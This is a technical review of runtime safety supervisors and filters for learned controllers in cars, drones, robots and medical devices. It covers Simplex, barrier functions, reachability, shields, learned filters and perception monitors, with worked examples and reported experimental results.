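The checks may also be too slow for the larger groups. On a laptop, the program simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. If checks finished late, the aircraft would stay safe by following the stored plan, but the primary controller could not make progress. A faster program or several processors running in parallel could reduce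 the delay.

### Learning from interventions

Each time a supervisor steps in, it identifies a command that would have been dangerous. Phan and colleagues use these commands to retrain the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation predicts the effect of each one, and training penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region.

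A simulated rover ran from 10,000 starting points, and the supervisor intervened in 456 of the runs. The network was then tested without a supervisor from another 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it issued an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, the figures were 8 and 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller with obstacles in other places.

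The other main test used a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. No controller can take insulin back out of the body, so the backup can only switch off the pump, and it must do so before the dose becomes dangerous. The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

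Depending on how a network learns from interventions, a supervisor can prevent accidents during training and still leave the network completely dependent on it. In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, the supervisor replaced each dangerous command during training. Networks that learned from the replacement as if they had issued it themselves later issued an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks that were instead penalized for the dangerous command issued none.

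### Several machines at once

The F-16 test used a single checker that examined the plans of all the aircraft together, but a large group of machines may have no central computer to run such a checker, or may lose contact with it. In the Distributed Simplex Architecture, each machine runs its own supervisor, following rules designed so that if every supervisor keeps its own machine safe, the whole group is safe. There is a general proof of this property, and the architecture has been tested on flocks that avoid collisions, ground rovers and a small electricity grid.

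When two cars drive towards each other on a narrow road, their supervisors must divide the gap between the cars in the same way. If each car brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second, and each supervisor reserves half the gap for its own car, both must start braking when they are 77.4 metres apart. Neither supervisor needs to know the planned actions of the other car's primary controller. But if one car has no supervisor, or its supervisor divides the gap differently, the other car can follow its rule perfectly and still collide.

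### Two controllers on one computer

Neural networks usually run on large software libraries under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, which makes their timing hard to predict and gives attackers many possible ways to break in. Putting the backup controller on a separate computer would protect it, but small robots may lack the space and power for one. Nesti and colleagues instead run both controllers on one chip using a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines.

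The network runs in one virtual machine, and the monitor and backup controller run in another. Only the second machine has access to the motors. The network receives measurements and returns a proposed command through a fixed channel. If no new command arrives in time, the monitor treats this as a fault, so a slow or crashed network does not delay the backup controller.

The pendulum needs a command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 milliseconds. A longer test might well have found one that exceeded the limit, but the system would then switch to the backup. The calculations that decide whether to switch took only a few millionths of a second.

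The pendulum's monitor checks whether the current state is inside the estimated safe set, but it omits the part of the switching rule that predicts the state one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out because computing time was short, their estimate of the safe set was cautious, and the problem it prevents never arose in their experiments. The monitor may still work reliably, but the proof no longer covers it. This is like letting the car wait to brake until 33.3 metres remain and relying on its brakes being better than the formula assumes.

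Their rover drove along a corridor, measuring distances with a laser scanner. The supervisor lowered the speed limit as obstacles came closer, and finally stopped the rover. The wheels slid on the floor, so the researchers set the distances for slowing and stopping by experiment instead of deriving them from a model. In the reported tests, the rover stopped short of a wall from its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the supervisor reacted within a tenth of a second when someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover.

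The side limits were smaller because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger limits would have caused many needless stops. The researchers considered them sufficient partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but this makes safety depend on the primary controller again. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more but still finished the course. This is encouraging, although the side limits had not been designed for that speed.

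### From avoiding collisions to completing missions

A car can drive without hitting anything and still miss a required stop, enter a closed area or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the supervisor to cover such failures. Before the car carries out a high-level command, a monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or unable to complete its mission.

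They tested this in a highway simulator by inserting faults into the commands, with 108 runs for each method. Without a supervisor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. An ordinary Simplex supervisor left this figure unchanged and detected none of the mission faults, as expected, since it checks only for danger on the road. The new monitor raised the figure to 73 per cent. In a smaller test of 36 runs, where a neural network chose the commands, the monitor raised completion from 28 to 75 per cent.

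With a one-step prediction, the car completed 52 per cent of its missions and the fallback controller intervened about 17 times per run. Predicting four steps ahead raised the completion rate to 72 per cent and cut interventions to about five per run. Longer predictions made little further difference.

In all 30 failed runs, the fallback had already taken over but could not prevent the failure. In 24 of them, the car also broke a limit on ordinary driving safety. The fallback follows the lane and slows down, but nobody has proved that this keeps the car within its limits in dense traffic. The monitor checks that the car will respect those limits for the next few steps, but not that the fallback could keep it within them afterwards. The induction proof does not apply to driving safety because the monitor checks it against the constraint set, not the safe set.

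Checking driving safety against a true safe set could fix that part of the design. Completing the mission is harder to guarantee, because although a car can avoid a wall indefinitely by stopping, no backup manoeuvre will get it to its destination once it has lost too much time or fuel.

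## How can a supervisor correct a command instead of replacing it?

When the Simplex rule triggers, the car's command jumps from the primary controller's proposal to full braking. A safety filter instead changes an unsafe command as little as safety allows. The guarantee has the same form as before. The main families of filter differ in how they determine which commands are safe.

### Control barrier functions

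A control barrier function measures how much room the machine has before it reaches the edge of its safe set. The function is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a car heading for a wall, engineers can use the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the filter as an optimisation problem that the computer solves at every step. If *u*<sub>des</sub> is the acceleration that the primary controller proposes, the filter finds the acceleration *u* that

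minimises (*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

The constant α determines how fast the car may use up its margin. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, and a margin of 5 metres by at most 5 metres per second. The permitted rate falls to zero along with the margin, so *h* never becomes negative and the car never leaves the safe set.

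The distance *d* shrinks at speed *v*, and accelerating at *u* lengthens the stopping distance at a rate of *vu*/*b*. The rate of change of *h* is therefore −*v* − *vu*/*b*, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that deliver 6 metres per second squared and α = 1 per second, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to the wall | Margin *h* | Limit on acceleration |
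|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | may hold its speed |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | must brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | must brake fully, at 6 m/s² |

Suppose the primary controller keeps commanding a constant speed. The Simplex supervisor that checks each command every 0.2 seconds would brake at the full 6 metres per second squared once about 37.3 metres remained. The barrier filter starts to act at 53.3 metres. It brakes gently at first, reaches about 3.5 metres per second squared after one second and peaks at about 5.4. The ride is smoother, and the filter cannot flip rapidly between controllers because it does not switch between them. However, it interferes 16 metres earlier, when the car is still in no danger.

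Engineers can choose a point between these extremes by changing α. With α = 5 per second, the filter first acts at 37.3 metres, the same distance as the Simplex supervisor, and within half a second it is braking at about 5.5 metres per second squared.

Braking gently does not make the filter less dependent on its model. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the filter with α = 1 commands that much when the car is travelling at about 17 metres per second with 30 metres left, but the car then needs 36 metres to stop.

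A machine that can move in several directions gives the filter more choice. Suppose a robot that can change its velocity almost instantly is 1 metre from a wall, and its primary controller proposes moving at 2 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it. With α = 1, the robot may approach at only 1 metre per second, so the filter halves the speed towards the wall and leaves the speed along it unchanged. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula for this kind of correction instead of running an optimisation program. The paper also proves that a rule derived for continuous time holds approximately when a computer updates the command in steps. The possible error shrinks with the length of the step, which in the paper's simulations is typically a hundredth of a second or less.

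The hard part is finding a valid *h*, which has to include the stopping distance. The plain distance to the wall, *h* = *d*, doesn't work because its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so no command can affect the condition at that moment. For an aircraft or a walking robot, there may be no known formula for the stopping distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies finding a valid *h* as the main difficulty when a machine's actuators have limits.

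They review a way around it that they call Backup CBF. The computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and uses the smallest margin along the simulated path as *h*. The filter then corrects the primary controller's command so that the manoeuvre remains available, usually without carrying it out. As with Simplex, engineers need a backup controller and a small set of states in which it can stay safe, but the filter corrects commands gradually instead of switching to the backup controller.

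### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Engineers can also calculate the safe set by computer, using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method requires a model of the machine, its actuator limits, a definition of failure and a bound on disturbances such as wind. For every state, it calculates the smallest margin from failure that the machine would have from then on under the best possible control. If this margin is negative, no controller can guarantee that the machine will avoid failure.

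The calculation treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game. Suppose a slope or a tailwind can add up to 1 metre per second squared to the car's motion. The controller tries to keep the car away from the wall, while the opponent picks whatever disturbance brings it closest. The opponent's best choice here is to push forwards constantly, which reduces the effective braking from 6 to 5 metres per second squared, so stopping from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres instead of 33.3. For a drone flying between two walls, the worst gust depends on the drone's position, speed and tilt, so the computer has to work out the game state by state. A drone that can avoid the walls against this opponent can avoid them in any real wind within the bound.

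In the standard method, the computer divides the states into a grid and sets each point's value to its present margin from failure. It then works backwards in time. At each point, it finds the command that gives the best result, assuming the worst disturbance in response to it. If that result is worse than the present margin, the computer lowers the point's value. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

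With 100 grid points for each variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, which a laptop can handle easily. Four variables need 100 million points and six need a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes per point. A drone model usually has 12 variables (position, angles and their rates of change), so it would need 10²⁴ points. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of this method at about six variables.

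This computation produces the largest possible safe set, up to the accuracy of the grid, and the filter only has to look up values while the machine is running. Filters of this kind usually step in only near the edge of the set. A rule that the value must never fall would also be safe, but it would prevent the car from ever driving towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a hybrid that lets the value fall quickly far from the edge and slowly near it, like a barrier function.

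### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does most of its computation while the machine is running. At each step, it searches for a sequence of commands that stays within the limits over the next few seconds and ends in a terminal set, a small group of states that engineers already know to be safe. It picks a sequence whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed command. The machine carries out only that first command before the filter plans again.

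If a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, by the same induction used for the stored plans in Black-Box Simplex. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, the filter searches for its own plan and can adjust the proposed command instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. If that set contains only stationary cars and the filter plans 2 seconds ahead, no plan exists for a car at 20 metres per second, because it needs 3.3 seconds to stop. The filter would hold the car to about 12 metres per second even on an empty road. Engineers can lengthen the plan, which takes more computation, or find a larger terminal set, which again requires some work in advance. Schoellig and colleagues note that the search is straightforward when both the model and the limits are linear. Otherwise the computer may find a plan that is only the best among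 similar plans, or fail to find one that exists.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used such a filter on a small drone. In simulation, it planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second. They let the plan exceed the limits at a penalty so that the search always had a solution. The filtered drone broke no limits in the final simulated tests, but with this change the theorem no longer guarantees that result. For the real drone, the guarantee required a bound on the model's error. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but they treated the biggest errors as outliers and designed the filter for 0.052. This made the filter less cautious, but the real drone had already violated the assumption behind the proof.

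A safety filter can keep a machine safe but still leave it stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car whose learned controller proposed four ways to park, each with a weight. An ordinary predictive filter stayed close to the proposal with the greatest weight. In 50 scenarios where a wall blocked the side the controller initially preferred, this filter never parked the car and typically stopped it near the wall. Their filter includes all four proposals in one search, so it can switch to another when the preferred one is blocked. Over 100 scenarios, it parked the car 98 times when planning one second ahead and 99 times when planning two, with no collisions.

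Jun and Joa's search needs no terminal set because their simulated car can stop from its top speed of 3 metres per second in a tenth of a second, a deceleration of about 3 g. No ordinary car can brake that hard, so the test is better evidence about getting stuck than about avoiding collisions. They also prove a bound on how much the filter can reduce performance, but it is very loose. With common settings, even a small change to the controller's behaviour makes the bound larger than the total reward available.

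Some filters skip the search and only simulate. Model predictive shielding simulates one step under the primary controller and then the backup, like the check in the previous section. Kim and colleagues point out that this can be needlessly cautious, because it judges safety by the backup manoeuvre. For example, suppose a car is about to cross a railway line with no train near. If it drove on for one step and then braked, it would stop on the tracks, so the filter rejects the command, even though driving on for three seconds and then braking would be safe. A filter called gatekeeper tries many times for switching to the backup and accepts the command if any of them works. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the primary controller alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in more. But the car would then rely on the primary controller to keep driving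 while it is on the tracks, so the supervisor has to be able to hold the car to the plan it approved.

### Shields

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events and are hard to express as limits on distance or speed. A shield enforces such rules on a system that moves in discrete steps. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "within ten steps", and supply a finite model of the system.

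Take a junction where a learned component sets the traffic lights once per step. It can give green to the main road, give green to the side road, or turn everything red. There are two rules:

- After one road's green, the other may turn green only after two steps of red for everyone.
- Neither road may go more than ten steps in a row without a green.

In temporal logic, the second rule for the side road is **G F**<sub>≤10</sub> *side*. **G** means "at every step" and **F**<sub>≤10</sub> means "now or within the next ten steps".

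To build the shield, a program lists every state of the junction, defined by which lights are on, how many all-red steps have passed and how long each road has waited. There are at most 726 states. The program marks the states that break a rule. It then marks every state from which all permitted actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.

If the main road is green and the side road has waited ten steps, every action brings the wait to eleven, so the program marks this state. It also marks the state where the side road has waited nine steps, because the two all-red steps would bring the wait to eleven. At eight steps, the side road can still get its green in time, because the two all-red steps bring the wait only to ten.

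The finished shield is a table of allowed actions. If the side road has waited eight steps and the learned component proposes keeping the main road green, the shield blocks that action, even though no rule would be broken for another three steps. The only action still allowed is turning all the lights red. Where the table allows several actions, the learned component can choose among them. The shield interferes only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable.

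The guarantee covers every sequence of actions if the finite model is right. If the signal hardware sometimes takes an extra step to change, the table is wrong. Each new counter multiplies the number of states. A third road with its own ten-step limit would multiply the 726 combinations by 11, even without counting the extra light settings. For a car or a drone, engineers must first divide continuous positions and speeds into cells, which raises the same problem of scale as the grid in reachability. Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which work on such a finite abstraction, from other filters, which work on the original system. But usage varies. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers who train controllers by trial and error often call any supervisor a shield, and model predictive shielding involves no temporal logic.

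### Filters that are themselves learned

A humanoid robot has too many variables for a reachability grid, and nobody can write down an exact barrier function for its whole body. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value that reachability would compute. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For a safety filter, the reward depends on how close the robot will come to causing harm. Researchers call the resulting controller a policy.

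*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) corrects the commands of a humanoid with 29 joints that must walk without any part of its body entering an area reserved for people. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action, and a second learns to make the smallest correction that brings this estimate below zero. The paper compares 4,096 simulated runs of this method with 4,096 of a simple barrier function that treats the robot as a point able to change its velocity instantly.

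| Filter | Runs without a violation | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Simple barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Simple barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Simple barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The learned filter reduced the number of unsafe runs from about 804 to 2 and kept 97 per cent of the reward. The most cautious barrier in the table was equally safe but kept only 90 per cent. With α = 1, the barrier earned almost the same reward as the learned filter but had about 12 unsafe runs. A designer might still accept the extra unsafe runs in simulation in exchange for a rule that an engineer can read.

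The results were much worse when something pushed the robot at the start of each run. Only 22 per cent of runs were safe without a filter, compared with 85.5 per cent with the learned filter and 84.5 per cent with the best barrier. Some pushes were probably too hard for any controller to recover from, but nobody knows how many. In such cases the learned filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm, and the robot learned to fall away from the protected area. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, but did not measure how often it worked.

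Learning the correction also saves time. Replacing the second network with a search through 1,025 possible actions made the filter 18 times slower and, in one of two test environments, less safe.

The filter's designers state that no formal guarantee remains. The harm estimate contains learning errors, the correction network only approximates the right answer, and its training has to weigh safety against staying close to the proposed action. In a simple test with a single moving point, halving the weight on safety made almost no difference, but reducing it to a quarter of its normal value cut the share of safe runs from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The designers could not work out from the theory where between these values the filter would fail, so they had to find out by testing.

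A guarantee can still hold if the learned part only makes proposals and something else checks them. Oh and colleagues trained a backup policy and a value function for a simulated robot car, and built two filters from them. The first relied on the learned value function to identify safe states. Violations still occurred, but fewer than without a filter. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the learned backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop without breaking a limit. No violations occurred with this filter in any of five training runs on either of two tasks.

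Like Black-Box Simplex, the second filter does not need the network to be right, but it needs an accurate simulation and a safe state to end in. Oh and colleagues had both, since they could use the simulator itself as the model and a parked car is safe. A humanoid robot in mid-stride cannot easily reach a safe state, and engineers most want learned filters for this kind of machine.

### Training behind a filter

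If a policy will always run with the filter, it makes sense to train it with the filter too. The policy can then explore without crashing, and it learns how the filter will respond. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a drone trained this way broke its limits in 0.22 per cent of training steps, against 83 per cent for one trained without the filter or any penalty for violations. The filtered drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a good score, but each step took 11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3, so training in the fast simulator took about twice as long. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a real drone, where steps can't be sped up and crashes cause damage.

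Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit what a policy can learn, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. Their perfect filter passes every action that keeps the machine in the largest safe set and replaces every other action with one that does. The policy can still carry out every safe behaviour and only safe ones, so its best achievable reward is the same as that of the best safe policy. In their experiments, policies trained behind the two learned filters earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

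Few real filters meet that definition. The barrier filter with α = 1 makes the car start slowing down 53 metres from the wall, although it could safely hold its speed for another 16 metres, so the theorem doesn't cover this filter. A policy trained with such a filter may be the best one for that filter but still slower than necessary.

Adding a filter only after training lowers performance more than training with it. The drone policy trained without the filter scored 222 out of a possible 250 on its own, while breaking limits, and 200 once the filter was added. The policy trained with the filter scored 214, and its commands changed much less abruptly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a policy that had not learned to allow for the filter earned less than half the reward of one that had. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes the aim as a policy that learns to "cooperate with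 the filter" and so avoids unnecessary corrections.

But a policy can come to depend on the filter. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not tested | 51.4% |
| Behind the filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| With a penalty for unsafe proposals | not tested | 91.9% |
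| Behind the filter, with the penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained only with the filter did worse without it than a policy that had never had a filter. It had not learned to avoid dangerous commands, because the filter corrected them before they did any harm. Some of the pendulum networks in the previous section came to depend on their supervisor in the same way.

The penalty removes most of this dependence by lowering the reward whenever the filter has to correct a proposal, so the policy learns which proposals are unsafe. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can then run without a filter, and they used it that way on a real humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They left the filter out partly because noisy estimates of the robot's position make such a filter hard to run. In their results, however, failures rose from 10 to 73 in 1,000 without the filter,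 which is a reason to keep it where it is practical.

The drone experiments support the same conclusion. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, the score fell from 214 to 31 with a light penalty. With a penalty ten times heavier, the score stayed at 211, but the drone still broke its limits. A good score without the filter is therefore not evidence that the policy has learned to be safe.

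A controller that learned behind a filter, without a penalty for needing correction, can weaken the safety case even when nobody intends to remove the filter. The controller may be at its most dangerous just when the filter fails, so the two together may provide less protection than the two separate layers engineers like to count. Such a controller will also trigger the filter more often, though training can reduce this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy for a drifting car needed heavy corrections early in training and few by the end.

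## What if the supervisor misjudges the state of the world?

The proofs for Simplex and for safety filters assume the supervisor knows the machine's true state, but a real supervisor has only measurements. A laser scanner measures the distance to a wall directly, and engineers can cover its known error with a margin. But finding a pedestrian in a camera image takes a neural network, which may miss the pedestrian altogether. A safety filter would then calculate its command as if the road were empty.

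Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional monitors often treat the output of perception as correct. Their survey covers newer monitors that check perception itself.

### Monitors for perception

A monitor on a moving car has no record of the right answers, so it has to look for indirect signs of error.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three such monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks the operating domain, using satellite positioning and motion sensors to confirm that the aircraft is within 3 nautical miles of the runway, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and on a normal descent path. These rules are simple enough for engineers to verify. Only 64 per cent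 of the 12,212 available training images met them, and the researchers discarded the rest.

Checking position cannot detect a dirty lens or fog, so another monitor compares each image with the training data. It rejects an image whose brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges or variety of pixel values is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. It might miss a lorry parked on the runway, because all four measurements could still be normal. The last monitor runs after the network has processed the image. It raises an alarm if values inside the network fall outside the ranges they had when the network found runways correctly.

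Some input checks are neural networks, such as autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them. An autoencoder rebuilds images well when they resemble its training data, so a poor copy suggests that the image is unlike that data. Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the network that detects pedestrians may still make errors on an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

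Uncertainty estimates are meant to replace the network's confidence score, which is often too high. One method runs the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and another runs several separately trained networks. If the answers disagree, the monitor treats the result as uncertain. Ten runs need about ten times the computation of one. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use, and that the approximations are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

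Checks over time look for detected objects that abruptly appear, disappear or change size, since real objects don't. The monitor that Yang and Wang tested was of this type, so it missed a pedestrian whom the detector consistently labelled a statue.

Other sensors can also reveal steady errors about an object's shape or position. A laser scanner will register an object 30 metres ahead whether or not the camera network recognises it, and a second camera may detect what the first missed. But laser measurements alone won't show whether the object is a person or a statue.

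Designers can also train a monitor to predict how accurate the network will be. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, added haze and blur of different strengths to photographs of German road signs and measured how often a sign-reading network was right at each strength. They then trained a second network to assign each image to one of three bands of expected accuracy. Above 70 per cent, the car drives normally. Between 40 and 70 per cent, it limits its speed, which gives it more time to read each sign. Below 40 per cent, it stops or hands over to a person. This links the alarm to a sensible response, but the monitor is another learned component, and its training covers only the kinds of damage that the designers thought to simulate.

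Nobody can yet say which of these methods works best. Ferreira and colleagues cite a benchmark in which several of them gave unsatisfactory results, despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many perception monitors flag unfamiliar images as a way to catch the network's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. The network in the study labelled 94 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, and still labelled 80 per cent correctly after the photographs were brightened by a factor of two. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images and accepted all the ordinary ones would discard four correct labels for every wrong one, and would miss the network's errors on 6 per cent of the ordinary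 photographs.

To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which they could do because they knew which images they had added or altered. They tried 27 sets of unfamiliar images, each with two networks. When the added images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

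The share of errors a supervisor catches could be much lower in service than in a test, because it depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network is right about 94 per cent of familiar images and always wrong about objects it never learned. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors. If only 10 in every 1,000 images in service are unfamiliar, the same detector catches 10 of about 69 errors.

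One detector in the study, which records the normal range of values inside the network, caught 75 per cent of errors on average, and 68 per cent of its alarms were justified. Guérin and colleagues raised the share of errors caught to 77 per cent, with almost no extra false alarms, by leaving out training images that the network had mislabelled. They also compared six monitors and found that the ranking changed when they scored them on catching errors instead of spotting unfamiliar inputs.

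These experiments used small photographs of single objects, so the percentages don't apply to a car, but the distinction still does. Dario and colleagues use it in their runway tests by counting the dangerous images a monitor rejects, the dangerous ones it accepts and the good ones it rejects needlessly. Even the network's error rate is only a rough guide to danger, since mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does. The safety case needs the monitor's coverage, which is the share of dangerous errors it catches in time. A later section discusses coverage.

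### A verified detector beside the network

A supervisor that only needs to know whether something is in the way can check for obstacles directly, without evaluating the neural network. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed such a supervisor for driverless cars in *Perception Simplex*. While the network detects obstacles and plans the route, a conventional algorithm groups the points from a laser scanner into objects. If the algorithm finds an obstacle in the car's way that the network has missed, the car brakes to a stop.

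The conventional algorithm can miss things too, but engineers can work out when. It always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The algorithm will then detect anything at least half a metre high within 40 metres. If it gets a new scan every half-second and the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time from about 19 metres per second. An obstacle 30 centimetres high is certain to show up only within 20 metres, so a car that must stop for it has to stay below 13 metres per second.

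The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road or an oncoming lorry. It also concerns only whether an obstacle exists, not what it means. This limit matters in cases such as the road closures that robotaxis failed to heed, which the next section describes.

Perception Simplex also stops too often. It has no information about lanes, so it may brake for an object beside the car's path. The neural network does detect lanes, but safety standards don't let a verified supervisor rely on unverified outputs. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, work out when it could do so without losing the guarantee. They draw a diagram of which functions depend on which, and sort them by their relation to the network's obstacle detector:

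- **Independent functions are allowed.** Lane detection qualifies because it doesn't use the results of obstacle detection, and obstacle detection doesn't use the lanes.
- **Upstream functions are barred.** If the obstacle detector depends on a step that prepares the sensor data, a fault in that step could mislead both the network and the supervisor.
- **Downstream functions are excluded for now.** Feeding the route planner's output back to the supervisor would create a loop, which the proof does not cover.

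Under these conditions, if only obstacle detection fails, the car is as safe with Synergistic Simplex as with Perception Simplex. If lane detection also fails, neither design guarantees safety, but Synergistic Simplex is worse. Suppose a lane error by itself causes an accident 10 per cent of the time, an unsupervised obstacle error does so 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the supervisor half the time. With both errors present, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 91 per cent without a supervisor, 10 per cent with Perception Simplex and about 50 per cent with Synergistic Simplex.

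Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like one with faulty brakes. This is true of a lasting fault that steers the car into oncoming traffic. But a brief lane error that might have been harmless under the old design could now make the supervisor ignore an obstacle straight ahead. The two functions are also "independent" only in the sense that neither uses the other's output, so they can still fail together. In the tested car, one driving network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so glare might corrupt both.

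The researchers tested each design ten times in each situation in the CARLA driving simulator. To make the network miss an obstacle, they replayed the commands it had given on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

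The gain came from releasing the accelerator instead of braking hard when an object was in the next lane. The test took place in clear weather with no other traffic, and it assumed correct lane detection. It therefore shows that lane information prevents needless stops, but not how the car behaves when that information is wrong.

When the supervisor in Synergistic Simplex rejects a plan, it also sends information about the obstacle to the network and lets it propose another plan before braking. The driving network in CARLA couldn't accept such information, so the researchers tested this part in a different simulator, where the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

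### The risk of repeated proposals

A second try is harmless if the supervisor never accepts an unsafe plan, as the proof for Synergistic Simplex assumes. But a supervisor that works from uncertain measurements will occasionally accept one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly repeated tries can add to this risk.

Suppose a supervisor tests each proposed command separately and wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe ones. The primary controller keeps making unsafe proposals until one passes. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals passes is

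1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a supervisor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each unsafe action, the probability that it approves at least one is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. This can happen even when the controller is not adversarial, because many planners generate a batch of candidates or try again whenever the supervisor rejects one.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. If they all come from one wrong distance measurement, the supervisor may admit every proposal or none, and the chance stays at 5 per cent. If the errors never coincide, it rises to 50 per cent after 10 tries and 100 per cent after 20. Designers could compensate with a stricter test, but they would need to know the maximum number of tries in advance.

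### Certifying the whole set of permitted actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the supervisor compute the full set of permitted commands before it checks any proposal. This set may contain an unsafe command, meaning one after which the backup might be unable to keep the machine safe. If the probability of this is 5 per cent for a given decision, it stays at 5 per cent however many proposals the controller makes, because further proposals do not change the set.

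To build the set, the supervisor starts with a range of states that very probably contains the true one, and permits only commands that are safe in all of them. The car in the Simplex example is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and its sensors place the wall between 38 and 42 metres away. If the wall were at 40 metres, the middle of the range, the car could safely accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, because it would need only 38.7 metres to do that and then brake to a stop. If the wall were at 38 metres, it could not, so the supervisor limits acceleration to about 0.96 metres per second squared. Every permitted command is safe as long as the true distance is in the range.

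Wan and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the right quantity to control is the probability that the set of allowed commands contains an unsafe one. This equals the highest probability, across all possible primary controllers, that the machine carries out an unsafe proposal. No controller can exceed it, because the machine carries out only proposals in the set. A controller that knew the true state could reach it by proposing an unsafe command whenever the set contained one.

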